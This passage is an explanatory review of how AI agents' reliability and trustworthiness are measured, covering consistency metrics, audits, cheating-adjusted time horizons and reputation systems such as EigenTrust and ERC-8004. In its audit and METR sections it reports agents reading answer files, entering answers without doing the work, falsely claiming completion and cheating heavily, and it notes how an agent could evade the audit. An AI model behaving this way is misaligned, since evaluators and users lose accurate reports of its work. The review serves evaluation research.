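| Predictability | Knowing when it is likely to have failed | 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's own confidence |
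| Safety | Avoiding serious violations | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

For outcome consistency, a task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so an agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but readers shouldn't interpret the consistency score alone.

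The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The safety score can also hide one, because it gives minor violations a severity of 0.25 and the most serious a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a most serious violation in 1% of tasks.

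The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. From τ-bench, the researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2 and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used a language model to judge whether it had violated any constraints.

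The testers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where they could. Results still varied, and Rabanser and colleagues attributed this to technical causes such as tiny rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once.

### What the reliability study found

The study's figures for outcome consistency differ between versions. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, gives a range of 30% to 75% for 14 models. The draft's formula mistakenly gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. The old figures are still useful because they amount to the share of tasks on which an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time.

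Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, uses the corrected formula and gives a range of 0.55 to 0.87 for 15 models. The rise is not evidence that agents improved, because the corrected formula gives partial credit for mixed results and the set of models changed.

The corrected scores still tend to be too high. With five runs, an agent whose true chance of success is p will score (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5 on average. The erratic agent would average 0.49, although its true value is 0.36. The Princeton researchers chose this formula to describe the runs they observed, but someone relying on an agent wants to know about future runs.

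The tracker also shows why consistency scores should be read alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another that solved 50.3% scored only 0.55. The weaker agent probably scored well mainly because it failed the same tasks every time.

Reworded instructions caused more trouble for many agents than broken tools did. Most agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to tool failures, while prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an agent with a 50% success rate drops to 38% when users phrase the same requests differently. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how well an agent will handle real customers, who may ask to "end my plan" when the test said "cancel my subscription".

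Newer models estimate their overall chance of success better than older ones, but many still don't give reliably higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. The AUC of the agents' confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate agent, with an 80% success rate, was one of the two that scored 0.54. Newer models also violated fewer constraints, but mistakes with charges and refunds were still their most common violation.

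Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because even useless agents can score well for consistency and robustness. The two scores are also strongly correlated, at about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

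The tracker includes no models newer than those in the published paper, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The Thinkingbox results suggest it may not. GPT-5.2's pass^20 was only about a quarter of its average success rate (11.75% against 46.28%), while GPT-6 Astra's was about four-fifths (46.89% against 58.31%). This is one benchmark with different tasks, but the change is large.

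Rabanser and colleagues think reliability would stop mattering for high-stakes work only if agents succeeded 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach those rates. They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that they tested only one scaffold per benchmark. The τ-bench results come from just 26 tasks, so they are a rough guide even to other airline tasks.

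### Whether the agent earned its successes

While checking their own software, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers to GAIA tasks. Many agents had also gone to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers blocked both for the final version. An agent that looks up the answer in all five runs will have perfect consistency and a pass^5 of 1, so researchers can't detect this problem by repeating runs.

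Sediqin and colleagues designed an audit that can. It applies four checks to results that a benchmark has already recorded:

- Competence: the auditors run the benchmark's grading code again on the agent's saved work and see whether it confirms the recorded result.
- Reward hacking: they trace each correct value in the answer to a calculation the agent ran or a source it read. A value that the agent simply typed in, without doing the required work, fails the check.
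- Deception: they compare the agent's claim that it succeeded with the result of the new grading.
- Reliability: they run the task five times and see whether the score stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

They applied the audit to 108 professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They couldn't rerun the grading code for 11 tasks, which left 97 for the first three checks. They repeated 50 tasks with all five configurations. The last column covers only the results on those 50 that the benchmark had recorded as passes.

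| Model | Answers without the required work (of 97) | False claims of completion (of 97) | Unstable tasks (of 50) | Passes that cleared all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 17 | 11 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 55 | 23 | 4 of 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 35 | 12 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 40 | 9 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 27 | 14 | 1 of 13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest unstable tasks, 18% compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also gave by far the most answers without doing the required work. A test that only repeated the tasks would have made it look like the most dependable of the five. The auditors also found unsupported answers among recorded passes, in 10 of the 21 they examined for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 of the 22 they examined for Claude Opus 5.

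In one case, the benchmark gave GPT-5.6 Sol full marks for annotating clinical gene variants. The new grading confirmed the score, but the instructions contained the value the agent should have computed, and its answer matched that value. When the auditors repeated the task five times, the agent scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

The audit seems to be right when it flags an answer as unsupported. The auditors checked all 49 flagged answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and all 14 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 by hand, and confirmed that every one was unsupported. The audit is more likely to miss an unsupported answer than to flag a supported one. When the auditors planted correct answers in runs the audit had cleared, it caught 36 of the 38 that had no source, but only 2 of the 45 that the agent's code had printed. An agent can therefore evade the audit by writing a script that prints a made-up number.

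A failed check also doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive, because a claim of completion counts as false whenever the work fails grading, whether or not the agent could have known. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false claims were overstatements that involved no concrete defect, whereas nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's were about work with a concrete defect, such as a missing file.

Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. The other 65 were not necessarily fake. Ten failed because nobody could run the grading code again, and leaving those out raises the share to 19 of 74, or 25.7%. Others failed the last check because their results varied. An agent with a 95% chance of passing a task would still fail that check about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5).

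The reliability check can also be too lenient, because it measures only whether the five new runs agree with one another, not whether they match the recorded score. One of the 19 passes that cleared every check was a Gemini 3.6 Flash result that had a recorded score of 1 but scored 0 in all five repeats.

These problems affect the exact percentage more than the main finding. Even without the reward hacking and deception checks, which a language model helped with, the other two checks reject 50 of the 84 passes.

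Sediqin and colleagues repeated the audit on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents' work on the command line. Of 180 recorded passes, 76 (42.2%) cleared all four checks, and instability was the most common reason for failing. Copying an answer is harder on Terminal-Bench because most tasks ask for working code rather than a number. The agents could still have written code just to satisfy the tests, and this audit would not detect that.

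### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

How testers count cheating can strongly affect an agent's measured performance. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model had a 50% chance of completing it. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks and counts breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes as cheating.

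R&D World reports three results from the same runs:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement, and its tests aren't reliable at 270 hours.

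Such differences come from how testers count cheating. Suppose an agent solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the four cheating attempts, the rate is 3 of 6, or 50%. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those four tasks as on the other six. This probably overstates the agent's ability if agents cheat mostly when a task is too hard for them. Discarding attempts also removed much of METR's evidence about long tasks, which is why the confidence interval for its 71-hour estimate is so wide.

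For a trust score, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because a relying party that asked for honest work didn't get it. But 11.3 hours isn't a good estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do if cheating were impossible, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. A profile that lists the rates of honest success, cheating and failure would be more informative than any single figure. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's post, because it drew on confidential information. METR still published the unflattering finding.)

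### Whether the results carry over to other tasks

Repeated runs and audits give strong evidence about the tasks tested, but even those results can change. Sediqin and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4.6's stability twice with the same settings. In the first round, 25.3% of 87 tasks were unstable. In the second, which used 50 of the same tasks, 46.0% were unstable. That is 23 tasks, compared with about 13 expected at the first round's rate. The difference looks too large to be due to chance alone, so the conditions may have changed without the testers noticing.

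Stability on one benchmark is weaker evidence of stability on another. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 was less stable than Claude Opus 5, with 19 unstable tasks out of 50 compared with 11. On Terminal-Bench, it seemed slightly more stable, as 13 of its 47 recorded passes (28%) changed when the auditors looked at repeated runs, compared with 12 of 34 (35%) for Claude Opus 5. Both differences could be due to chance, and the Terminal-Bench runs came from public submissions with different settings. But a company looking for the more stable model would have chosen a different one depending on which benchmark it used. It would learn more by running 20 or 30 of its own tasks several times with both models and reading how they reached their answers.

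## Scores built from ratings by users and other agents

A company that can't test an agent on its own tasks may use ratings from earlier users instead. A rating is less direct evidence of the agent's behaviour than a checked outcome, because it also depends on what the rater saw, their standards for good work and their honesty.

Dishonest ratings do more than add noise. Suppose a share h of raters report truthfully whether the agent succeeded, and the rest praise it whatever happened. If the agent's true success rate is p, the share of positive ratings is

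hp + (1 − h)

With h = 0.5, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets 80% positive ratings, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 95%, so a 30-point difference shrinks to 15. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this, because the average converges on the inflated rate. A Beta score built from thousands of ratings would put a very narrow interval around 0.80 for the weaker agent, although it succeeds only 60% of the time.

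### When ratings have predicted later sales

Research on human marketplaces shows that ratings can still be useful. Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser studied eBay sales from 1999 and found that a seller's past feedback helped predict how later sales would go. However, the score that eBay displayed, positive ratings minus negative ones, was far from the best predictor. Only about half of buyers left feedback, and about 99% of it was positive.

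Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, also working with eBay data, found that missing ratings are informative. They divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales instead of by the number of ratings. If 60 of one seller's 100 buyers leave a positive rating and 90 of another's do, and nobody leaves a negative one, both sellers have 100% positive feedback, but the new measure gives them 60% and 90%. Buyers who dealt with sellers that scored well on this measure were more likely to return to eBay.

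Those buyers had paid for something, received it and could usually tell whether it matched the description. Buyers from AI agents may be less able to tell. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where language models write the product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63 to 80%, even with an instruction to be honest. The platform never learns the truth and sees only complaints. Apart from random noise, the complaint rate is

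dH + e(1 − H)

where H is roughly the share of buyers who are misled, d is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and e is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. With invented values of H = 0.10, d = 0.60 and e = 0.05, the complaint rate is 10.5%.

Yang and colleagues also assume that misled buyers complain less about trusted sellers. Their settings imply that d is about 4.6 times as high for a seller with no reputation as for one with a perfect reputation. Dividing d by 4.6 lowers it from 0.60 to 0.13 and reduces the complaint rate to 5.8%, barely above the 5% that an entirely honest seller would get. If this assumption is right, ratings are least informative about the sellers with the best scores, but nobody measured the effect in a real marketplace of agents.

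### EigenTrust

A scoring system can give more weight to raters who have good reputations, but those reputations also come from ratings. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) dealt with this circularity in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off fake files as real ones.

Take three agents, A, B and C. Each counts its satisfactory dealings with each of the others, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and replaces any negative result with 0. Suppose this gives:

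| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | – | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – |

The algorithm first normalises these ratings by dividing each one by the rater's total. A then gives 0.5 to B and 0.5 to C, B gives 1 to A, and C gives 0.5 to A and 0.5 to B. This stops a rater from gaining influence by claiming many dealings, but it also makes C's two dealings count as much as A's twenty.

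Next, the algorithm propagates trust. Every agent starts with an equal share, 1/3. In each round, it passes its whole share to the agents it has rated, in proportion to its normalised ratings:

new A = B + 0.5C

new B = 0.5A + 0.5C

new C = 0.5A

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.208 |
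| Fixed point | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

At the fixed point, the shares are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, and putting them into the three equations returns the same values. In their patent on the method, *Method and system for reputation management in peer-to-peer networks*, Kamvar and Schlosser describe this result as the left principal eigenvector of the matrix of normalised ratings.

A ranks first even though its raw ratings total only 5, compared with 11 for B and 10 for C, because B gives all its trust to A. EigenTrust therefore assumes that an agent that provides good service also gives good ratings, which may not be true.

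The scores are also shares of a fixed total, not probabilities. A's 0.444 doesn't mean that A succeeds 44% of the time, and in a network of a million equally good agents, each would score 0.000001. A relying party can rank agents by score but can't compare the scores with a delegation threshold such as 0.95 without measuring how often agents at each level succeed. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, members who used the scores to choose whom to download from received far fewer fake files.

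### False and discarded identities

In an open system, one operator can register many false identities, which security researchers call Sybils, and have them rate one another. If C's identities rate only each other, trust still flows to them from A but none flows back, so in the basic version of the algorithm they eventually hold all of it.

As a defence, EigenTrust starts with some members marked as trusted and returns a fixed share of all trust to them in every round. The table shows the effect when A is the trusted member and the share is 20%.

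| | A | B | C's identities together |
|---|---|---|---|
| C rates honestly, no trusted member | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| C's identities rate only each other, no trusted member | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C rates honestly, A trusted | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| C's identities rate only each other, A trusted | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

This protection is partial, since C's group still nearly triples its share. But the group gets 0.59 whether it has two identities or two thousand, because the limit depends on how much trust the honest agents send to the group.

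In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a general result about such defences. It concerns symmetric scoring rules, which use only the pattern of ratings, so renaming the participants doesn't change the scores. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman summarises the result as showing that any symmetric system is vulnerable to false identities in theory. False identities can reproduce any pattern of ratings found among honest participants, and the rule then can't distinguish the copy from the original.

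An asymmetric rule treats some participants differently from others, for example by measuring trust outwards from the person asking. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that some of these rules can't be manipulated with false identities. The drawback is that two people may get different scores for the same agent, or that everyone must accept somebody's choice of trusted members.

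Operators can also discard an identity with a bad record and start a new one, as Jøsang and Ismail warned. A bad rating can then cost an operator no more than the new identity does, including the business lost while it builds a record. If that total is $50, misconduct that earns $200 is still profitable, however low the old identity's score falls. Raters can abandon their identities too, so scoring them does little to deter dishonest ratings.

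Identities that are easy to create matter most when they let dishonest raters outnumber honest ones. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, simulated dishonest ratings in Cairn, a rating service for agents and tools that uses a version of the Beta score with forgetting. Some agents gave every other agent the lowest rating. While these agents were a minority, Cairn rated almost no honest agents as untrustworthy, but as the dishonest agents' share approached half of the population, it rated nearly all honest agents that way.

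### A public registry for agents and feedback

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard that lets anyone register an AI agent on a public blockchain and lets others post feedback about it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the feedback posted under the standard on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in January and February to 13 May 2026.

A feedback record contains the agent's identifier, the rater's address, a number with its decimal places, and two free-text tags, such as "uptime", that indicate what the number measures. The rater can also link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner or operators. It accepts ratings from any other address, even if the rater has never paid for or used the agent.

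| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average of these ratings must meet to work as a trust signal, and found that it met none of them:

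- Commensurability: the numbers must measure the same thing on the same scale. In practice they include marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same tag can differ. On Ethereum, the median value under "review" was 4, but a quarter of the values were 86 or higher.
- Robustness: a few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score at will. The registry's summary is a plain average of numbers with almost no limits, so one extreme value can outweigh any number of honest ratings.
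- Groundedness: each rating must reflect a real interaction. Between 98.7% and 100% of the records on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.
- Economic soundness: changing a score must cost more than anyone could gain by it. The median cost of posting a rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055. On Base, the median agent with identifiable payments had received about $0.70.

The lack of a common scale is perhaps the most basic failure, because the average rating would mean little even if every rater were honest. The economic failure has involved only tiny sums so far, and the study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a score.

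If the scores measured a lasting property of an agent, its scores on two blockchains should roughly agree. For 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a buyer who checked one blockchain would have learned almost nothing about an agent's score on the other. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which would weaken any correlation, and the pairing relied on owners' own declarations that the two identities belonged to the same agent.

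### How the study inferred coordination

A new address needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent currency to each reviewer. They grouped and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including across blockchains. They ignored funding from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), because many unrelated people may use the same one.

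This method can flag innocent reviewers, because a cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from a single ordinary account, and a company might set up addresses for its users. It can also miss coordinated reviewers who have separate sources of money. On Base, a single operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. This is one of the clearest cases of coordination in the study, but the rule about smart contracts probably kept these addresses out of the flagged share. Xiong and colleagues report no error rate for the flag.

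On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on the blockchain. Of those ratings, 73.2% were exactly 70. Whatever the group's purpose, its ratings are not independent opinions.

Coordinated ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Xiong and colleagues recalculated the scores of agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, leaving out the flagged reviewers' ratings. The median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. The inflation on Ethereum is the most worrying because it was concentrated among agents with a valid registration and a declared service, the ones a buyer would be most likely to hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these agents.

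### Whether outside services can repair the scores

ERC-8004's designers don't present the raw average as a trust score. According to Xiong and colleagues, they warn in the specification that false identities can be used to manipulate unfiltered ratings, and they leave scoring and filtering to outside services. Anyone who requests a summary must specify which reviewers to include, and can restrict it to one tag. The designers also expect services that rate the reviewers to emerge.

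Xiong and colleagues answer that these reviewer-rating services don't exist yet, that filtering by tag fails when people use the same tag on different scales, and that any outside service would have to use the same unreliable feedback. They mention one company, Helixa, that calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but only people who use Helixa benefit from them.

The designers' position is reasonable for a standard, since a public record of claims lets competing services try different methods. But a filter can only remove ratings, and on Base, removing the flagged ones leaves 86.8% of rated agents with none. Better evidence has to be collected when someone posts a rating. Xiong and colleagues recommend, but haven't tested, a fixed scale for each tag, medians instead of averages, a limit on each funding group's influence, and a link to a payment or task that the registry can verify.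 Verification would be essential, because on Base flagged reviewers posted 92.6% of the records that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among records with no evidence.

A system can also limit a buyer's possible loss instead of estimating the agent's chance of success. In *AgentValve* (2026), Zhang, Luo and Kate propose that each agent extend a limited amount of trust, measured in dollars, to others. A payment goes through only if chains of these amounts connect the buyer to the seller and cover the price. If honest agents extend a total of $20 to a dishonest group, the group can't put more than $20 of the honest agents' money at risk at any one time, however many identities it creates.

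In a test with up to 10,000 false identities, the losses at risk stayed within the limit. This design caps L in the delegation threshold but does not estimate p. It also relies on a set of members whom everyone accepts as honest from the start.

### Popularity and quality on Moltbook

Platform ratings may also measure something other than reliability. Chard and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters against a written scale, producing 14,966 ratings.

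The agents' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with their upvotes. Three comments are a small sample, and noise can hide a relationship, but even if half the variation in each measure were noise, the correlation between the underlying qualities would be only about 0.06 (0.03/0.5). Median "karma", the platform's reputation score, was 117 for agents rated below 0.35 and 116 for those rated 0.65 or higher.

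Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity and carries almost no information about trustworthiness as the judge rates it. It is plausible that karma measures popularity, but the study validated neither karma nor the judge's ratings, because it did not test whether agents with better ratings or more upvotes did tasks more reliably. A second model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the same comments, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with Gemma's. As with the two judge models in Proactivity-Gym, this agreement is evidence that the ratings are consistent, but it does not show that they measure trustworthiness.

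The model judge seems to have measured the quality of the comments. The most common criticisms of the low-rated agents were low effort and self-promotion, and their average score for good faith was fairly high, at 0.73. The quality of an agent's comments may not show how well it does other tasks, such as issuing refunds correctly. The study is good evidence that upvotes can't replace a quality rating, but a company choosing an agent for real work would have little reason to rely on either.

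### Raters that share a model

Agents can give misleadingly similar ratings even when all of them are honest and have different owners. If they run on the same language model, they tend to make the same mistakes. When n raters have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With ten raters and a correlation of 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more copies never raises it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A score based on hundreds of ratings could therefore reflect little more than one model's opinion.

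*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in debates, where several agents answer the same question and a system combines their answers. Its method weights each agent by its reputation but limits the total influence of agents that share a model. It also checks each new answer for quality and signs of manipulation, so an agent with a good record can't rely on its reputation alone.

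The tests compared the method with alternatives including EigenTrust and the Beta score. They used 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and emotion labelling, with ten agents per debate. In the attacked runs, three of the ten agents were malicious.

| Correct answers | Best alternative | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no attack | 59.25% | 66.75% |
| Mathematics, under attack | 54.37% | 61.95% |
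| Programming, no attack | 79.50% | 77.75% |
| Programming, under attack | 77.92% | 78.15% |

MiniRep did substantially better in mathematics, but it made almost no difference in programming under attack and did slightly worse in programming without an attack. The results on emotions were also mixed. The tests compare complete methods, so they don't show how much of the gain in mathematics came from limiting the influence of agents that share a model and how much from checking the current answers.

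MiniRep also requires information about which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry such as ERC-8004 could provide it. But in Xiong and colleagues' data, fewer than 30% of the agents registered on Ethereum and Base had a valid registration file.

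## One overall score or a score for each skill

An overall trust score combines an agent's results on every kind of task. It uses all the evidence but hides specialisation. If one agent is better at payments and another at scheduling, no single number can rank them correctly for both jobs. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) proves the same for rankings that differ between benchmarks. People also trust an agent more with some tasks than others. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, students trusted one agent less with email than with files.

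A separate score for each skill can show that an agent is better at some skills than others, but each score is based on fewer results. Suppose an agent has attempted 60 tasks, ten for each of six skills, and succeeds at about 80% of them. The standard error of its success rate is about 0.05 overall but 0.13 for each skill.

### Borrowing evidence from related skills

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, describe a compromise that counts results from other skills at a discount. Suppose an agent has attempted n_j tasks in skill j and succeeded at a share o_j of them. To score it for skill k, let each task in skill j count as W_kj of a task in skill k, with W_kk = 1. In effect, the agent then has Σ W_kj n_j tasks and Σ W_kj n_j o_j successes, summed over all skills j, so

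score for skill k = Σ W_kj n_j o_j / Σ W_kj n_j

The weights determine what kind of score this is:

- If every weight is 1, the formula divides all successes by all tasks, which gives the overall score.
- If every weight except W_kk is 0, only o_k remains, which gives separate scores.
- If related skills have a weight of β, between 0 and 1, and unrelated skills a weight of 0, the result is partial pooling.

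In an invented example, agent A has completed 18 of 20 payments but 1 of 2 bill-splitting tasks, while agent B has completed 12 of 20 payments and both bill-splitting tasks. With β = 0.1, A's score for bill splitting is (1 + 0.1 × 18)/(2 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.8/4 = 0.70.

| β | A's score for bill splitting | B's score for bill splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate scores) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
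| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1 (overall score) | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The agents tie at β = 1/6, so the choice of β determines which one gets the job. Their payment scores hardly change at β = 0.1, because 20 direct results outweigh two discounted ones.

Borrowing reduces random error but adds bias if the agent's true success rates in the two skills differ. Let d be that difference, n and m the numbers of tasks in the target skill and the related skill, and v the variance of a single result, taken to be the same in both. If a share w of the score comes from the related skill, the expected squared error is

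w²d² + (1 − w)²v/n + w²v/m

This is lowest when w/(1 − w) = (v/n)/(v/m + d²). Since w/(1 − w) also equals βm/n, the best weight is

β = v/(v + md²)

With v = 0.16, d = 0.2 and m = 20, the best β is about 0.17, but it falls to about 0.002 if m rises to 2,000. A fixed β of 0.1 would count those 2,000 payments as 200 bill-splitting tasks, which would far outweigh a short direct record. Nobody knows d for a particular agent in advance, but a marketplace could estimate the typical size of d from agents with long records in both skills.

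Xia and Wang tested partial pooling in simulations with 12 agents and four skills. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen agent's true success rate falls below that of the best agent available. When agents differed widely and had only one result per skill, regret was 0.107 with pooling and 0.176 with separate scores. This advantage disappeared as results accumulated. When skills were unrelated, pooling with a fixed β made the choices slightly worse. An adaptive version, which multiplies β by the measured correlation between two skills and ignores negative correlations, avoided this problem.

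### What the AppWorld logs show

To find out whether real agents specialise, Xia and Wang used public logs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The logs cover 14 agents, built from four scaffolds and four models, that all attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang treated each task's main app as the skill it required, which gave seven skills: files, phone, notes, bill splitting (Splitwise), music (Spotify), to-do lists and payments (Venmo).

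| Choice of agent | Success rate | Tasks completed (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent for everything | 0.488 | 82 |
| Best agent for each app | 0.542 | 91 |
| Best agent for each task | 0.798 | 134 |

The best agent varied by app. The best for phone tasks ran on GPT-4 Turbo, while the best for payments and the best for music ran on GPT-4o in different scaffolds. But choosing the best agent for each app completed only nine more tasks than using the best single agent throughout, about a sixth of the 52 gained by choosing the best agent for each task.

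On a harder AppWorld test set of 380 tasks, choosing by app raised a graded score by only 0.010, compared with 0.041 on the original tasks. Xia and Wang report the gain on the harder set only for this graded score. Both results concern separate scores, so the evidence that partial pooling helps comes only from the simulations.

### How much of the gain could be chance

Each app has about 24 tasks, so an agent's success rate on one app has a standard error of up to √(0.25/24), or 0.10. The agent with the highest rate is probably both good and lucky. Xia and Wang picked the top agents and measured their success on the same logs, and they report no test on held-out tasks.

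If three agents each had a 50% chance of success on every task, the highest scorer would on average score about 0.85 standard errors above its true rate. That is 0.086 on a single app with 24 tasks but only 0.033 on all 168 tasks. Choosing a winner for each app would then seem to beat choosing one overall winner by about 0.053, close to the reported gain of 0.054, even though no agent specialises in any app.

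Real agents tend to fail the same hard tasks, which would make the illusory gain smaller, while having more than three close contenders would make it larger. The calculation therefore shows that chance could produce a gain as large as the one on AppWorld, but doesn't prove that it did. Xia and Wang consider separate scores worthwhile when the gain on existing logs is at least 0.03, but chance alone could easily produce a larger gain than that.

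Their other results also fit this explanation. When they split the original tasks by difficulty, leaving only 9 to 12 per app, the gain on the graded score rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. On the harder test set, with about 48 tasks per app, the gain was 0.010. Xia and Wang attribute the pattern to the correlation between skills, which was lowest in the small groups. But small samples also make correlations look weaker and winners look better. Picking the winners on half of each app's tasks and scoring them on the other half would help distinguish between the two explanations.

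The figure of 0.798 needs even more caution. It counts a task as solved if any of the 14 agents succeeded in its one recorded attempt, so lucky successes can raise it, as they can with pass@k. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) found that such a ceiling for three models ranged from 97.4% to 98.6% depending only on which of each model's answers the researchers kept. But luck doesn't fully explain these ceilings. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers per question from nine models, and its ceiling stayed close to the original 82.7% when a model had to be right in the majority of them.

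### Newer evidence on specialisation

The AppWorld agents all use models from before 2025. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) ran newer models on the benchmark, including GPT-5.4, but it was testing libraries of written instructions and did not look for the best agent for each app. The best recent comparisons test models on answering questions, which is simpler than operating apps.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared 33 models on 21 datasets and found that none was best in every domain. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model averaged 68.01, while choosing the best model for each dataset averaged 73.10. Like the similar gain on AppWorld, this gain of about 5 points comes from choosing models after seeing their scores. The best practical method, which had to choose a model from the question alone, averaged 71.94.

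Specialisation matters less when one model is far ahead. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, always using the strongest model gave 96.13% correct answers, and choosing the model with the highest estimated chance of solving each problem raised this only to 97.40%. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers estimated the chances and measured the gain on the same 30 answers per model and problem.

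*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) gives more support to separate scores. The best of its 14 models answered 245 of 294 questions correctly, while at least one model was right on 274. The paper attributes most of this 29-question gap to the type of task, which a score for each skill could capture. However, the gap is small enough that a few lucky answers could change the result.

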